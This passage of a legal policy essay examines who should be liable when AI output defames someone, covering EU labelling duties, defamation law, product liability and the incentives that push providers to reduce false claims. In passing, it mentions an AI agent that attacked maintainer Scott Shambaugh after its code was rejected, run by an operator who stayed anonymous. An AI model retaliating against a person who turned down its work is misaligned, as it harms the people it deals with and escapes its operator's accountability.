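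Companies can also exploit these rules by naming the wrong person as responsible. A website with no real editor could name a student who needs the money, or a company with no assets. Under the EU's rule, somebody must actually review the text and hold final legal responsibility for it, so a name alone isn't enough. An authority could fine the deployer for leaving off the label. But if the only publisher Brandt can sue is a company with no assets, she could win her case and collect nothing.

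Insurance would help with this. A legislature could require anyone who publishes AI text on a large scale to carry libel insurance, much as drivers must insure against accidents. Insurers would also have a reason to ask how carefully the publisher reviews its output. But the requirement would make publishing more expensive for honest small newspapers, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a large scale.

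### Nobody to name

Making the user accountable achieves little if nobody can find them. The operator of the AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh came forward voluntarily, and only anonymously. Shambaugh's project already required any new code to have a human behind it who understood the changes. That rule justified rejecting the agent's code, but it gave Shambaugh no way to reach the person running the agent.

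The EU's labelling duty has the same weakness. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, probably including the user who posted about Brandt on a neighbourhood forum. Reed Smith notes that a platform that only hosts other people's content isn't a deployer either. The provider must mark its output in a way software can detect, but the Code exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking, and the sentence about Brandt is far shorter. So a version of the chatbot's sentence could reach her neighbours without anyone having a duty to label it.

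The Commission's guidelines on AI agents are more promising. According to Reed Smith, agents should disclose both that they are AI and on whose behalf they are acting. If agents had done this reliably, Shambaugh would have known whom to contact. But an operator who wants to stay anonymous can give a false name or run open-source software modified to leave the name out.

A better reply is to hold someone else responsible if the user can't be found. The product directive does this by making a shop pay if it doesn't name its supplier. English libel law treats websites similarly. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a website operator has a defence if it didn't write the post, but it can lose that defence if the victim can't identify the author, complains to the operator, and gets no proper response. This gives the operator a reason to pass on the complaint or remove the post.

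Such a rule would probably have got the sentence about Brandt taken down, even without the user's name. But it may also lead a cautious website to remove true accusations when somebody complains. Someone who posts about a real crime under a pseudonym could lose the post just by not answering an email in time.

### Why would a provider improve its model?

If the person who publishes or signs an output pays for all the harm it causes, the provider may have little reason to make its model produce fewer false claims. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that people publish a million chatbot texts about other people in a year, and one in 1,000 contains a false accusation that does $5,000 of damage. The total damage is $5 million. Checking the texts would cost users $10 per text, or $10 million in total, which is twice the damage. The provider could spend $1 million to prevent 800 of the 1,000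 accusations, avoiding $4 million of damage, but it has no direct reason to do so if only users pay.

Lawyers who have paid fines may well demand a better model, but most users will never face a legal claim, so they are unlikely to pay much more for a chatbot that is slightly less likely to falsely accuse someone of a crime.

Lawmakers can deal with this by naming more than one role. AB 316 applies to developers as well as users, and the product directive makes manufacturers liable even if a user was also careless. The directive also prevents manufacturers from using a contract to avoid paying an injured person, which matters because providers' terms of service commonly make users responsible for outputs. Defamation law has no comparable rule, however, and the provider in version B could still blame the user or point to its warnings.

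Making the provider liable for everything would create the opposite problem. The user in version A wanted the accusation published, and he would have even less reason to hold back if the provider had to pay for it.

### Where contribution still matters

Once a rule makes two parties liable, they may need to divide the payment between them. The bicycle manufacturer that has paid the injured rider can try to recover some of that money from the software company, and the two law firms in *Lacey* had a joint debt to settle. AB 316 likewise allows evidence of other people's fault. Evidence about who introduced an error is useful in these disputes. But the rider has already been paid, so a rough or disputed estimate of each company's share does less harm than it would if the rider's compensation depended on it.

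Under the product directive, a court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, for example if the rider ignored a warning not to use the bicycle until the software was updated. The court then has to compare the rider's fault with the defect, and a rule about roles can't settle that comparison.

Intent depends on what a particular person did and knew. Under Utah's criminal rule, a prosecutor who accuses someone of intentionally prompting an AI to commit an offence has to prove the intent. For the user who typed "Write a lie that will ruin Ida Brandt", the prompt itself proves it. For the user in version B, a court would look for signs that he doubted the accusation before posting it, such as a message asking the chatbot whether it was true.
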